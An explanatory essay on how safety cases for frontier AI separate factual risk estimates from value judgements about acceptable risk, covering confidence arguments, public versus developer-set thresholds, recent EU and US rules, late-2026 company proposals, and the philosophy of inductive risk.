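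Here is an example with invented numbers. Evaluators give the model 100 tasks that resemble steps in a serious cyberattack, and it fails all of them. Experts judge that a model able to complete 2% of such tasks would have a yearly probability of about 10⁻⁷ of causing an event with 1,000 deaths, and that a model able to complete 10% would have a probability of about 10⁻⁵. The developer therefore sets its red line at 2% under the stricter limit and 10% under the laxer one. It wants to be 95% confident that the model is below the red line. As a safety margin, it pauses training if the measured success rate reaches half the red line.

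If a model's true success rate is p, the probability that it fails all n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, evaluators need enough failures in a row to bring this probability down to 5%.

| Part of the case | Limit of 10⁻⁷ | Limit of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0 of 100 tasks completed | 0 of 100 tasks completed |
| Red line | 2% | 10% |
| Failures in a row needed | 149 | 29 |
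| Success rate at which training pauses | 1% | 5% |
| Are the results sufficient? | No, 49 tasks short | Yes |

Both columns have the same test results, model description and record of how evaluators ran the tests. The red line, sample size, safety margin and rule for pausing training differ, and so do the verdicts on other models. For example, a model that completed 5% of the tasks would be over the red line in the first column and under it in the second.

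The threshold might also affect which hazards the author analyses. A chain of events with a yearly probability of 10⁻⁸ uses up a tenth of a 10⁻⁷ limit but only a thousandth of a 10⁻⁵ limit. An author working to the stricter limit would have to study it, while one working to the laxer limit could reasonably cover it in a sentence.

Some of these changes are harmless. Once the developer has chosen a red line of 2% and a confidence level of 95%, evaluators can calculate the figure of 149 from those two numbers without having any opinion about whether 10⁻⁷ is the right limit. The red line is more of a problem because it usually appears well below the threshold in the diagram, in a goal like "The model is below the red line for cyberattacks", which looks like a plain statement about the model. A reader who wanted a stricter limit than 10⁻⁷ might change the number at the top and leave that goal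 alone, without realising that the red line depends on the old limit.

The threshold, whether 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁵, doesn't determine the safety margin or the confidence level. Inductive risk enters in choosing these, for example in deciding that the developer should pause halfway to the red line, or that it should be 95% confident rather than 99%.

Authors can make the threshold easier to change by reporting measurements instead of verdicts. Readers can compare "The model failed all 100 tasks, so we are 95% confident that its success rate is below 3%" with whatever limit they prefer, but "The model passed the cyber evaluation" is useful only to those who accept the developer's red line. Even with measurements, a safety case is easier to reuse with a laxer threshold than with a stricter one, because a stricter threshold may require more tests. For example, evaluators working to a threshold of 10⁻⁵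 could have stopped after 29 tasks, and a reader who wanted to apply 10⁻⁷ would then need results from 120 more.

### Arguing separately for confidence

Hawkins and his coauthors propose a more thorough division into a safety argument, which explains how the system's design and operation control each hazard, and a confidence argument, which explains why anyone should believe the safety argument. They complain that safety case authors put anything that might bear on safety into one argument, which becomes so long and rambling that readers miss its weaknesses.

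For example, the safety argument for a component might cite a stress test to show that the component can withstand the forces it will meet. The confidence argument covers whether the testers followed the procedure and whether this type of test was suitable. Hawkins and colleagues link the two arguments with "assurance claim points", which are black rectangles on the lines of a GSN diagram. Each marks an assertion that an inference is sound, a context is appropriate, or a piece of evidence is sufficient. They report that in their early experience, this method made the arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller.

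Their main example is also an insulin pump. A context box defines "adequately safe" and "routine use", and an assurance claim point requires the author to show that both definitions are appropriate. This gives the case a specific place to defend the threshold, which a context box alone does not. But the only problem they mention with these definitions is that someone in a hospital might use the pump in an unplanned way, which concerns "routine use". They develop the confidence argument for a different claim point, about whether the design document is accurate, and never show how to defend "adequately safe".

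It would be hard to write one in their format, because every goal in the safety argument has to be a claim about the system or its parts. "Any probability below 10⁻⁷ is acceptable" is a claim about what people should tolerate, so G2 can't go in the safety argument, and the author would have to defend the threshold in the confidence argument. That argument deals with "assurance deficits", which are gaps in knowledge, such as not knowing whether testers used the right version of the software. Someone who thinks 10⁻⁷ is too lax may know everything the developer knows, in which case more testing wouldn't change her mind, and recording her objection as missing information would be misleading.

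The confidence argument is written separately from the safety argument, but it also involves value judgements, because its author must decide how much doubt is worth the effort of removing. Nobody can close every gap in knowledge, so Hawkins and colleagues let authors tolerate a gap if the effort spent on it reflects the associated risk. This is similar to ALARP, except that it applies to doubt about the argument instead of danger from the system.

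### How good and how far to trust

Bloomfield and Rushby similarly distinguish the question "How good does it have to be?" from "How much should we trust it?" They want an assurance case (a safety case broadened to cover properties such as security) to include a judgement on each. The first is how safe the system is, for example that its probability of failure is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. The second is how confident the assessors are in that figure. If they are 95% confident, they should expect to be wrong about one time in twenty.

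Readers need both judgements because a small chance of being wrong can matter more than the threshold itself. Suppose assessors are 95% confident that a model's yearly probability of causing a disaster is below 10⁻⁷, but think that if they are wrong it could be as high as 10⁻³. Taking both possibilities into account, the probability could be as high as

0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

which is 500 times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the assessors are wrong. Even if they were 99.99% confident, the remaining doubt would contribute 10⁻⁷ by itself. A developer who reports only that its estimate is below the threshold has left out the more important number.

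Value judgements affect both how much risk is tolerable and how confident assessors must be that a system stays within that limit. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the question of what risk is tolerable as social and political, and they want the analysis to consider who bears the risk and who benefits. But they also say that assessors need more confidence when a system could do more harm. They want assessors to consider the decision as well as the system, including how much damage a bad decision could do before anyone noticed and whether it would be possible to recover. For example, a company might offer a model on its own website, where it can withdraw it within an hour, or publish the model's weights for anyone to download, which it can't undo. The limit might be 10⁻⁷ in both cases, but on this reasoning the company should demand much stronger evidence before publishing the weights.

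### A numerical target and an ALARP claim

Another design, for AI components in safety-critical machines, divides the case by type of acceptance criterion. It places two claims near the top of the argument. One is that the component meets a numerical target at a stated level of confidence, and the other is that its developers have met the ALARP test for the remaining risk.

The numerical target is there because ALARP alone can be too weak for a new technology. An image-recognition system that misreads one stop sign in 200 might be as good as current technology allows, and so satisfy ALARP, but still be too unsafe to drive a car.

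The worked example is a driverless factory vehicle that has to recognise when a person is giving way to it. The component that does this may detect a signal that isn't there in at most one of N cases. Only the final testing, on data that the developers haven't used before, counts as evidence that the component meets this target. Work done while building and analysing the model counts only towards the claim that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The specification of the task and the monitoring of the vehicle in use support both claims.

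This design does fairly well on the changed-threshold test. If N goes from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the developers need far more test cases, but most of the ALARP argument can stay unchanged. The separation is imperfect because developers are also supposed to keep the target in mind while building the model. The design also doesn't specify how to derive N, so whoever supplies the target makes that value judgement outside the case.

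The value judgement in the ALARP claim is harder to separate from the factual evidence. Developers rarely know in advance how much of a measure, such as searching for better training settings, is enough. Under the design, they therefore continue until the improvements level off and further gains are no longer worth the cost. They can measure the improvements, but someone has to decide how much cost an improvement justifies. An author could state that judgement in a context box, as with the 10⁻⁷ figure. Otherwise, developers will make it each time they decide to stop working on a measure, and a reviewer will have no single place to challenge it.

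### Thresholds in reusable templates

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies related to AI safety cases and found that authors often fail to specify what counts as acceptable. Many claim that a system is "no worse than" some baseline without saying whether anyone has shown the baseline to be safe, or how large a difference would matter. To address this, Lee and colleagues provide reusable templates and patterns, including one for cases that rely on thresholds.

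The top claim in this pattern is that the system meets its thresholds in a given context. This is a factual claim, and an author can support it without calling anything acceptable. One argument connects the thresholds to measurable properties of the system, and another combines the measurements and deals with uncertainty. A third, called normative, justifies the choice of thresholds and explains which takes priority when they conflict. Under the pattern, the developer should also document how it selected the thresholds. As written, this structure is close to the version of the 10⁻⁷ case with separate goals for the facts and the values.

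Despite its name, the normative argument may contain little reasoning about values. In the pattern, the justification has to be consistent with a policy or regulation. Elsewhere, Lee and colleagues use "normative" for arguments that a system is safe because it conforms to recognised standards. In one of their examples, the argument is that the system follows the company's safety framework and that no system following the framework poses unacceptable risks. The first claim is factual, but the second depends on the value question of whether the framework allows too much risk, and the example includes no justification for it.

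Their case study uses a different pattern but includes a threshold. A government wanted to replace one of the two people who score bids for public contracts with an AI system. In a trial on 200 synthetic bids, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and human-AI pairs 2.8%. Lee and colleagues set the acceptance threshold at 5% and concluded that the AI system met it. They did not develop a normative argument, on the grounds that the government had already accepted the human process and its procurement policies.

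That may be a good reason to use human reviewers as the baseline, but it doesn't explain the 5%. It is also unclear what the 5% applies to, which any justification for it would have had to settle. Lee and colleagues describe it as a limit on the difference between the two processes, which was −0.2 percentage points, but they compare it with the AI pairs' own rate of inconsistency, which was 2.8%. If the limit applies to the difference, the AI pairs could be inconsistent up to 8% of the time, well over twice the human rate, rather than up to 5%. The AI system in this trial passes either way, but one that was inconsistent 6% of the time would pass only if the limit applies to the difference.

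## The view that public authorities should set the threshold

Supporters of this view want to divide responsibility between a public body, which would set a limit such as 10⁻⁷, and the developer, which would only have to show in its safety case that its model meets that limit. Much of the debate about this arrangement goes back to a 1983 US National Research Council report on toxic substances.

### The Red Book and its successors

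The report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, is usually known as the Red Book. US agencies were then regulating chemicals suspected of causing cancer, and critics complained that officials' policy preferences were influencing their scientific estimates. The Council's committee distinguished risk assessment, which estimates a hazard's health effects from the available facts, from risk management, in which an agency considers costs, politics and public values as it weighs its options and decides how to respond. Assessors identify the hazard, work out how harm varies with dose, estimate people's exposure, and combine the results into a description of the risk.

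The committee considered moving risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies but advised against it. It preferred that agencies keep risk assessment and risk management distinct in their thinking and their documents. The Red Book therefore supports documenting the two separately much more strongly than it supports assigning them to different organisations.

The committee also accepted that assessors make many choices that science does not settle, such as how to extrapolate from high doses in rats to low doses in people. It wanted agencies to write general guidelines for these choices so that officials could not tailor them to a particular chemical. An equivalent for AI would be a standing rule about what to conclude when a model fails every test but the evaluators had only a week to work with it.

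Later committees kept the distinction but objected to having experts finish the assessment before anyone else gets involved. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the Council recommended combining analysis with deliberation, in which the people affected help decide which questions the analysts study. For example, an analysis of deaths is of limited use to people who mainly worry about losing their water supply. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), the Council recommended that decision-makers, assessors and affected groups plan an assessment together, starting from the options available for reducing the risk.

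A regulator who applied the 2009 advice to AI would meet developers and the public before testing began, to agree on which harms and safeguards to examine. Evaluators would then run the tests without pressure from the regulator or anyone else to reach a particular result, and the regulator would judge the results against its limit.

### Legitimacy and incentives

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds for frontier AI and have better incentives than companies. Their main reason is that the risks are externalities, which fall largely on people who neither build the model nor profit from it. They would accept thresholds set by companies as a second-best option.

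A hypothetical company worth $500 billion can launch a model now or spend three months on safeguards, which would cost it $2 billion. Launching now adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the safeguards are worth their cost to society. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss from the disaster is at most $0.5 billion. It would make more money on average by launching now, even if its managers estimated the risk perfectly.

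The legitimacy argument applies even to managers who care only about human welfare. If they sincerely thought that faster medical research was worth the risk, they would still be imposing that judgment on people who had no say in it. Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, find the same idea in the work of Chauncey Starr, the engineer who tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour. Starr held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with quantifying the effects of a risk, and he saw experts making the decision as a sign of an autocratic society.

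A public limit can also apply to every company. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. If each airline chose its own limit, the most cautious would pay for safety measures that its competitors could skip. A regulator can divide a limit on total risk among companies, which no company has the authority to do for its rivals.

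### Fixing the limit in advance

Companies have strong incentives to conclude that a risk is acceptable once they know how large it is. Suppose a developer finishes a model, estimates that its yearly probability of causing a disaster is 3 × 10⁻⁷, and only then discusses what is tolerable. The developer has already paid for the training and may have promised customers a launch date, so a limit of 10⁻⁶ will look more reasonable to its managers than one of 10⁻⁷. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the limit beforehand prevents this motivated reasoning. Where AI worsens an existing danger, someone must estimate the existing risk first, but the limit should still be set before anyone estimates how much risk the new model adds.

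A company could also set its own limit in advance, but it can usually revise that limit, and it is most tempted to do so when the limit is about to block a launch. A limit that only a regulator can change is therefore a stronger commitment.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed limit increases the incentive to produce low estimates of risk. A developer that cannot change a limit of 10⁻⁷ can still lower its estimate from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ by choosing more optimistic assumptions. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, require outside assessors, or split the risk into stages and have a different assessor estimate each one. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much the model helps with forming the idea, and others how much it helps with acquiring, growing, formulating and releasing the agent.

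Splitting the estimate makes it harder for anyone to aim at a particular total, but it does not remove a bias that all the assessors share. If the total is the product of five probabilities and each assessor understates theirs by 20%, the result is 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the correct value. A true value of 3 × 10⁻⁷ would then appear just below the limit. Separating responsibility therefore works best when someone other than the developer also checks the facts.

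### What public rules now fix

Public rules for frontier AI cover how developers must assess risk in much more detail than how much risk is acceptable. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. Governments had persuaded the companies to choose thresholds rather than setting any themselves. According to Koessler and colleagues, the commitments let companies define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors.

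The EU's binding obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to meet them. A company that signs the Code must define and justify its own criteria for accepting systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Code lists four such risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) but does not set a minimum number of deaths or a maximum probability.

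The Code constrains how companies apply their criteria. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies must include a safety margin for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to draw out its full abilities, and safeguards that users get around. Companies must also give their reasons for going ahead in a report on the model. They may express risk as a number or in words such as "moderate". The Code's example of a numerical format gives the probability as "X-Y%" and the severity as "X-Y EUR damage", and companies supply the figures.

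California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but not how probable it must be for the risk to count as "material". Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they define and assess their own thresholds, but the law sets no maximum level of risk.

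HSE's limit for major industrial accidents is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. California's SB 53 in effect specifies almost the same severity but no maximum probability. One developer could therefore accept a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 while another accepted no more than 1 in a million, and both could comply with the law.

New York's legislature came closer to setting an acceptance criterion. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. It set no numerical probability either, but a court could have ruled a developer's judgement unreasonable. Amendments then replaced this approach with one modelled on California's, and the amended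 law takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Severity | Probability | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | None stated | None stated | The developer, supervised by the European AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | None stated ("foreseeable and material") | The developer |
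| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | None stated ("unreasonable risk") | The developer at first, then a court |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Modelled on California's | None stated | The developer |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both the California law and the EU Code, shows how a developer fills the gap. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and it sorts models into tiers by capability, but it gives no probability at which a risk stops being acceptable. Its definition of systemic risk includes incidents with more than 50 "fatalities" but doesn't mention serious injuries, which California's threshold also counts. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 200 would therefore reach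 California's threshold but not the one OpenAI wrote down, though this may make no practical difference because OpenAI's definition is not exhaustive. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper uses the broader wording, which he says comes from certain frontier AI laws.

Public authorities have been more willing to set numbers for computation. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) finds that most proposals for international agreements also start from training computation. The proposed thresholds for regulating a model range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. These thresholds are easy to check, but they determine which models need scrutiny, not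 how much risk a model is allowed to pose afterwards. One proposal in the review defines a "tolerable" and an "unacceptable" level of risk. Only an international laboratory could develop a model above the first level, and nobody could develop one above the second until adequate controls existed. Both levels are qualitative, so some institution would still have to decide which models exceed them.

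This view is mostly a proposal rather than current practice. Legislatures have begun to specify which disasters matter, but they have left developers to decide what probability of disaster is acceptable.

### Whether regulators know enough

Critics can object that regulators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them. This is a serious problem for checking a risk estimate, but less of one for choosing a limit. A legislator does not need to know how a model works to judge whether one chance in ten million of 1,000 deaths is worth accepting for a given benefit. But she needs a rough idea of the benefits and of what would be lost under a stricter limit, and companies hold much of that information.

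Regulators also know things that companies don't. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know about their models' abilities and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors and weaknesses in society's defences. Estimating the risk from cyberattacks requires both kinds of information.

Enforcing a limit, though, takes much more work than setting a single number, because regulators have to examine each developer's reasoning case by case to check compliance. Koessler and colleagues think regulators can require developers to submit safety cases for this purpose, but may also have to produce their own estimates.

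Regulators must also decide how much evidence to demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, several of whom work at the European AI Office, examine this question under the EU principle of proportionality in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026). A regulator may require an evaluation only if it gives useful information about the risk, if no equally effective evaluation would be less burdensome, and if the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit.

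They compare three ways of testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing is weak evidence that it would succeed. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and gives stronger statistical evidence, but appears to be the most expensive of the three. A regulator could start with the cheapest test and require the others only if there are signs of higher risk.

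Mougan and colleagues conclude that balancing effectiveness against burden requires a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". If they are right, a regulator that sets a limit of 10⁻⁷ must still make a value judgement about whether a developer who ran only the cheapest test has done enough. If it leaves that decision to the developer, a lax standard of proof could undo a strict limit. Supporters of public thresholds therefore have good reason to want public authorities to set the standard of proof as well, although this brings value judgements into the assessment of the evidence.

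### Whether a limit permits harm up to the limit

A second worry is that with a limit, companies know how much harm they may cause. Suppose the limit on a model's yearly probability of causing a disaster is 10⁻⁷, and a developer's model is at 10⁻⁹. The developer could remove safeguards that annoy its users, let the probability rise 100-fold, and still comply. Without a limit, it might have kept the safeguards because it didn't know how much risk a regulator or a court would accept.

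Regulators can require more than compliance with the limit. Under a duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), for example, dropping a cheap but effective safeguard would be a breach even at a risk of 10⁻⁹. A regulator could also set several limits with different consequences. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing one limit might require a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests, while crossing another might require it to stop the project.

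Liability would give developers a reason to reduce risk below the limit set by public authorities if victims could sue even companies that had met it. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals for AI legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that under these proposals, companies would remain liable for the harm they cause even if they had complied with the new safety rules. Liability works better for moderate harms than for the largest ones, because a bankrupt company cannot compensate everyone.

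Every company that launches a model accepts some risk on other people's behalf, even when no limit is stated, and Koessler and colleagues note that companies already make these decisions implicitly. A published limit of 10⁻⁷ at least lets people see what they are being asked to accept and campaign for a stricter limit, such as 10⁻⁹. The objection is stronger against relying on a limit alone than against publishing one.

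### Capture by industry

The arguments for public thresholds assume that the public body acts for the public. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue that companies and AI safety organisations have already taken over deciding how much risk is tolerable. In their account, governments failed to agree on tolerances for AI, and technologists filled the gap by appealing to an arms race with China and to speculative existential risks. They say this has lowered safety standards, especially for military uses, and that companies' lobbying goes beyond the limits usually placed on scientific advisers to the US government.

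They contrast this with nuclear power, where they say US safety thresholds came largely from broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts, even during the Cold War. They want AI systems in defence and critical infrastructure to meet the thresholds that already apply there. They reject average human performance as a substitute because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do.

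Their own example suggests that the division of labour was less clear than this. To illustrate the older thresholds, they quote Starr's recommendation for nuclear power of an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year and a design target of 10⁻⁸. Starr, who had worked to commercialise nuclear power, was proposing the acceptable level of risk as well as estimating the actual one. This fits his view of the technologist's role if he was only advising and others decided, but an adviser who supplies the only number under discussion can strongly influence the decision.

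AI regulators would face the same difficulty, since much of the relevant expertise is in the companies. Company leaders are also proposing the rules. Terry (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026) complains that Amodei has repeatedly asked the government to impose his own proposed regulations on all frontier AI companies, and reports that his ideas have been poorly received outside Anthropic. A company's proposal may be good, but if a legislature adopted the company's preferred limit without examining alternatives, the company would in effect still be setting the threshold.

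The risk of regulatory capture is a weak reason to leave the decision with companies, because they would then control it directly. It is a better reason to worry about how a public body reaches its decision. A captured regulator could do more damage than no regulator if its lax limit overrode stricter rules elsewhere or persuaded the public that independent people had examined the risk. Amodei's proposals partly address this, since federal law would set minimum requirements and states could go further. Publishing the reasons for a limit, as HSE did, would also help outsiders notice when those reasons came from industry.

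A government might also choose a lax limit without industry influence. InfoCom reports that President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for milder rules. Khlaaf and Myers West regard such reasoning as a cause of weak thresholds, but an elected government is entitled to consider national security. People who support public thresholds because elected authorities are legitimate have to accept that those authorities may tolerate more risk than they would like.

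### What the public would accept

If the authority to set a limit comes from the public, the next step is to find out what the public thinks, and elections give only a rough answer. One commentator in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) interprets the 2026 US midterms as a message that voters are "unhappy about AI". That may be a reason to legislate, but it does not help a regulator choose between a limit of 10⁻⁵ and one of 10⁻⁷. An unhappy voter might be thinking of jobs, and might accept a small risk of disaster in return for better medicine.

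A survey about acceptable risk would have to tell respondents how many AI models the limit would apply to, because 50 models that each have a one in ten million yearly chance of causing 1,000 deaths would together have a yearly chance of about one in 200,000. Respondents would also need to know what they would gain, who would bear the risk, and how much a stricter limit would cost. Few people have a settled opinion on such a question before being asked, so small changes in wording could change the answers substantially.

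Deliberation addresses some of these problems by giving people time and information. Koessler and colleagues cite the public consultations that US nuclear regulators used to set their safety goals in 1983. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels where different groups would set AI thresholds together. Such a panel could examine the same risk stated both per model and in total, hear from people who disagree about the benefits, and explain its reasons.

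The panel's members would still disagree. If 60 out of 100 accepted a limit of 10⁻⁷ and the other 40 wanted a stricter one, somebody would have to judge whether the majority may impose this risk on the minority. Legislatures regularly make such judgements, which is one reason to involve them rather than rely on survey results alone.

### Proposals from the companies in late 2026

By the end of 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies were asking for common limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers build their models and how societies govern them, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, a public limit would give developers a target to work towards, as well as separating safe models from dangerous ones.

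Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his five proposals:

- Developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testing would be mandatory, and the government could block unsafe models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with the same kind of access as employees.
- There could be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helped to develop its successors.
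- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, according to InfoCom. This would give public authorities a role in both setting the requirements for a safety case and checking its facts. But coverage of the proposals does not specify an acceptable probability of harm. Amodei writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them "very small", which does not set a limit.

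The waiting period shows why a company might want the law to require more than the company does voluntarily. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to a "control rod" that slows the process by which AI systems help build better ones. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposes for legislation. A company that waited 90 days alone would fall behind its competitors, whereas a law would delay them all equally. The gap between Anthropic's plan and Amodei's proposal is some evidence that competition keeps voluntary standards low, though the company may also simply want to test a short wait first.

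On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They say "society must answer" the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence. They also cite their own pause in training that September, which they say put them at a real competitive disadvantage, as a reason for shared standards.

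The proposal doesn't specify how society would answer. According to another InfoCom article, it also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. The division of responsibility is unclear because "society" could mean a legislature that sets binding limits or a general consensus that companies interpret for themselves.

OpenAI's preferred basis for the thresholds is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next pieces of a text probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

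(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower values mean better prediction. The result depends on which text the developer uses and how the model divides it into pieces, so two companies' figures can fail to be comparable. InfoCom cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as acknowledging that comparisons between laboratories are difficult and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' progress on this measure, but it calculated the figures with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. A public body that set a limit on perplexity would, for now, have to trust each developer to report whether its model had crossed the limit.

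The limits would also change as confidence in safety techniques increased. This is sensible if the techniques really improve, but a developer close to a threshold has an incentive to become more confident in its safeguards, which is the problem that fixing a limit in advance was supposed to solve. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Pachocki had earlier called for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before crossing each threshold. If they agreed on those conditions before building the models, and someone else judged whether they had met them, motivated reasoning would have much less influence on changes to the limits.

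Some legislators want a stricter rule than either company proposes. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Amodei opposes a ban or a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A ban would settle the value question for the systems it covered, since under it no benefit could justify building them. Regulators would still need evidence about which systems humans can control, and a rule for what to do when that evidence is inconclusive.

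## The view that value judgements also shape the evidence

When a public authority sets the threshold for acceptable risk, a laboratory still has to decide how much evidence it needs before concluding that a model meets it. Some philosophers argue that the laboratory can't decide this sensibly without considering how bad a mistake would be. If they are right, value judgements still affect whether the model passes.

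### Why accepting a claim involves a value judgement

The best-known version of this argument is by Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. People had already pointed out that scientists use their values to choose what to study, and that scientists are human and have biases. Rudner found these arguments weak. Choosing a problem happens before the research starts, and scientists can treat bias as a fault to minimise. His own argument is about the research itself:

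1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
5. The seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter, so scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

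For example, we would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had considered that sure enough.

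The argument applies even if scientists never think consciously about ethics. An evaluator who uses a 95% confidence level because everyone else does is still relying on a convention about how often it is acceptable to be wrong. She could also ignore the stakes and use 95% for everything, but there seems to be little reason to want this, since that standard would probably be reckless for the drug and might be wasteful for the buckles.

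### Choices earlier in the research

The philosopher Carl Hempel, who coined the term "inductive risk", applied it only to the final step of accepting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists run the same risk when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer in rats.

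When researchers choose a method, they have to decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats should count as statistically significant. A strict standard makes them less likely to blame a harmless chemical but more likely to miss a harmful one. Blaming a harmless chemical burdens industry with unnecessary regulation, and missing a harmful one endangers public health. Using more rats would reduce both errors, but a two-year study with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

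Classifying the data was also difficult. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, and pathologists later examined the same slides of rat livers twice more, with different results. In the last review, done in 1990 at the paper industry's request, seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some of the growths, so they voted. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules on the basis of their review. Hiding which rats had received dioxin could not fully guard against bias, because the pathologists could recognise the liver damage at the higher doses.

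Even scientists who agreed on the classifications could interpret the results in two ways. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than undosed rats, which could mean either that there is a safe dose or that 50 rats per dose were too few to reveal a 1% increase in cancer. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that didn't.

AI evaluators make similar choices. For example, if a model gives a partly correct answer to a request for help with a weapon, a grader has to decide whether to count the answer as dangerous.

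Douglas thinks values help determine how much evidence to demand, but do not entitle scientists to believe whatever they would like to be true. Wanting dioxin to be safe is no evidence that it is. In her view, values matter little when there is hardly any doubt or when an error would have no consequences outside the research. She also considers the objection that the people who apply the science should weigh the consequences. She replies that scientists make many of these choices before officials see the results, so officials never get the opportunity.

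The Red Book committee had already accepted that science does not settle many of the choices that risk assessors make. *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, Douglas's dissertation on dioxin, goes further, concluding that the values involved in risk management have a legitimate role in assessment. The rat livers from the dioxin research are good evidence that experts had to use judgement. They are weaker evidence that experts needed to consider the stakes, because a pathologist could have counted the borderline growths separately and let the regulator decide what to do about them.

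### Reporting a probability

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first step of Rudner's argument. He thinks scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave other people to decide what to do about it.

Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be good enough for a vet inoculating a monkey, but not for a doctor inoculating a child. If a scientist only accepts or rejects the claim that the vaccine is safe, she will give one of them the wrong advice. Using the doctor's standard for both would be too strict for the vet. If she reports the probability instead, both can use it.

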